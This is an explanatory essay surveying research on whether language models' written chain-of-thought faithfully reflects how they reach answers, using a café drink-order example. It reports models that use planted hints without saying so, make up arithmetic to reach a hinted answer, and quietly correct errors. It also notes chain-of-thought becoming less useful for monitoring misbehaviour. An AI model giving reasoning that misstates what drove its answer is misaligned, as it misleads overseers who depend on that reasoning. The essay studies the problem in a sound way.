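A model externalises a decision only if it makes the decision in the text, so that different reasoning could have led to a different drink. If the model had already settled on tea before it wrote the reasoning, the reasoning only justifies the choice. Maar and colleagues regard such rationalising as implicit planning, in which the model writes towards an answer it has already chosen, as it might write a line of verse towards a rhyme.

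Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separately defines reasoning as necessary if changing it changes the answer. Necessary reasoning can still be a poor explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to regard a chain-of-thought as "externalized computational state" instead of communication. Similarly, a person may need sums on the back of an envelope to get a total, even though the sums don't show anyone else why the person added those numbers.

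### Planting a hint

One test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one influential example. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave arguments for the chosen answer.

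In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4, a model made up arithmetic that arrived at 4.

Barez and colleagues also describe models correcting mistakes without saying so. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. They conclude that nobody should accept a chain-of-thought as an explanation without further checks. Such lapses also occur without planted hints, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found them in a fairly small share of responses.

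In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. This measure is generous, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce that result. For less conspicuous hints, extra attempts made little difference.

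Their other experiment is more informative. Let *p*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. The hint's direct effect is

*p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

and its effect through the text is

*p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

where the old reasoning comes from the prompt without the hint and the new reasoning from the prompt with it. The effect through the text was above zero for every model and task with the professor's hint, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint had changed what the models wrote, and this in turn changed their answers.

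Hint tests may also be getting harder to run, because they only work when the model uses the hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models did.

### Altering or cutting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach with experiments that cut reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler.

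Removing a model's written reasoning can leave its answer unchanged even on a task where substituting wrong reasoning often changes it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time when given reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. The models did not need written reasoning for that task, but they often followed bad reasoning when they had it. A changed answer therefore shows that the text can influence a choice, but not that the model was undecided before writing it.

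Stopping a model at many points in its reasoning can show when it settles on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For Gemma 4 26B, the jump came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and for GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Much of the reasoning after that point looked like careful checking but hardly affected the answer.

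To confirm this, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the changes came after the decisive sentence, and 61% when they came before it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because altering the earlier numbers also removed the later text, which gave the model less chance to recover. Still, in these cases the model worked out its answer in the text. Before the decisive sentence, it often held other answers with some confidence and then dropped them.

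### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues used a probe to look for an answer in a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning, at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with 0.5 as chance. Scores were 0.99 or higher for judging social behaviour and spotting anachronisms, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging statements about sport, and lowest for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also raised accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models often worked out those answers as they wrote.

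A successful probe does not prove that the model has decided, so the researchers also pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer, and the models often switched. One then wrote reasoning to fit its new answer, including the false premise that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers kept pushing at every word of the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the state before the reasoning would have determined the answer by itself.

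A probe placed in the middle of the reasoning may also detect the option the model is about to mention, such as "tea", rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's final answer and another to predict the next option it would mention. They tested both just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option. The probe for the next mention was right 97% of the time, against 23% by chance, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

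Probes sometimes predict the final answer better than the next answer mentioned in the reasoning. Han and colleagues found a large difference in this direction when they tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with thinking on and let the probe use all the reasoning so far. They changed the model, task and type of probe together, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

### Whether harder tasks make the text matter more

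Written reasoning is arguably more than justification when a task needs more steps in a row than a model can take silently. The model then has to write out the intermediate results, and it cannot have settled the answer beforehand because it had no way to work it out. Its answers should therefore depend more on the text as tasks get harder.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by making the hints harder to decode. It gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with hints to the answers. Some hints were too complex for the models to decode without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these hints, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the hint.

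Part of this result is built into the test, since a model that cannot decode a clue silently has to write something. The test also showed that the models wrote steps that others could follow. However, they often did not say they were using a clue, even a complex one. Their text contained the calculation but could misrepresent where the numbers came from.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern when 11 models were given misleading hints. With simple hints, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they would have chosen that answer anyway. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the largest difference was 5 points, but models may have ignored these hints because they could not decode them. Dhoot also found little connection between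 how much a model needed written reasoning to decode a kind of hint and how often it followed such hints without mentioning them. Models often wrote out steps that they could have done silently, so writing out a step does not prove that the answer depended on it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, directly tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

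| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two models fit the prediction. The third was trained on a reasoning model's output and usually recovered from the bad step, so its low figures may reflect a tendency to check its work. The figure for Gemma on hard reasoning is probably too high, because people who reviewed a sample of its answers put the rate at 24%, but the automatic labels put it at 44%.

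Jia and Mu consider the differences between exam subjects, which all used the same format, their best evidence. Gemma ended up wrong 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts. But global facts are hard because a model may not have learned them, and recalling one takes few steps. A model that is uncertain about a fact may simply follow a confident false statement about it. The result supports a link between difficulty and dependence on the written text, but it does not particularly support the idea that the text matters because the model has run out of silent steps.

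The arithmetic results are closer to that idea. Changing a number misled Gemma 3.9% of the time in school mathematics and 64.5% of the time in a harder test of multi-step arithmetic. The size of the change made almost no difference.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with much larger models. They tried to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, using a probe, forced early answers and a second model that read the reasoning so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers revealed DeepSeek-R1's final choice long before the second model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, as the reasoning went on, all three methods improved at nearly the same rate. The contrast was less clear in GPT-OSS-120B, where some gap between the methods remained on the harder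 questions.

Scalena and colleagues, however, found that the point at which an answer settled depended more on the model family than on the task, although they had excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that individual steps mattered in 39% of cases when Kimi K2.5 sorted news by topic, but in only 1% when it did mathematics. How much the written reasoning matters depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, and a strong model may solve internally a mathematics problem that a weaker one has to work out in writing.

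*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found more unfaithful reasoning on harder problems. This can be true alongside the reply, though the two seem to conflict, because an answer may depend heavily on written reasoning that misdescribes how the model reached it. The reply is a good argument that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but a weaker argument that the reasoning accurately explains the answer.

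### Tea first, reasons afterwards

Working out Vera's order takes only two or three reasoning steps, so a strong model doesn't need to write them down. Simple choices like this are the ones where the written reasoning is most likely to justify a decision the model has already made.

The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on common sense and similar subjects. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after written reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer in 25% of cases for ordinary assistants, 24% for reasoning models, and 65% for distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger reasoning model. If stories work the same way, most models that would have given Vera tea immediately will still give her tea after written reasoning.

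The reasoning may have mattered even if the answer did not change, since a model may seriously consider water and then reject it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked confidence during the reasoning. In ordinary assistants it usually changed little, except on difficult science questions. In some distilled models, reasoning that never mentioned a planted hint still steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer.

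*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an explanation for cases like this in which the model has not chosen an answer in advance. Hidden information slightly influences each step, and the steps together lead to the answer. Suppose a model weighs 15 considerations, and the café raises the chance that each one favours tea from 50% to 60%. The majority will then favour tea 79% of the time instead of 50%. Each consideration may be sensible, and none has to mention that people usually drink tea in cafés.

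The difference matters for correcting the choice. If the café only influences the reasoning, a sentence about Vera's tablets near the start could change everything that follows. If the choice of tea is already fixed, the model may write that sentence and then add a reason to ignore it, such as that one cup will do no harm.

Researchers could find out which happens by combining these tests. They would first have the model choose a drink with no reasoning, then separate the direct effect of the tablets from their effect through the text, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints. Suppose water has a probability of 2% when page one omits the tablets and the reasoning is about the rain. Adding the tablets to page one but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 5%. Omitting the tablets but inserting the reasoning the model wrote when they were present raises it from 2% to 85%. The direct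 effect is 3 percentage points and the effect through the text is 83, so the drink depends almost entirely on what the model wrote.

Even then, the model might have worked out silently that Vera needs water and put that conclusion into its reasoning. Comparing this with the model's choice when it writes no reasoning helps to settle the question. If the model gave water a probability of 10% without reasoning, it probably made the decision in the text. If it gave water 90%, it could already make the decision without the text and mostly used the text to report it.

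A simpler test is to change the setting. If Vera walks into a bar and the model still writes that she is cold and wet, but has her order whisky instead of tea, then the rain didn't make it choose tea.

These checks matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought is substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models. That finding concerns only misbehaviour, but Astra's stated reasons for a choice as simple as Vera's drink order are also weak evidence of why it made the choice, because it could have chosen without writing them. A reader would learn more about whether the tablets mattered by deleting them from page one and running the scene again than by reading Astra's reasons.
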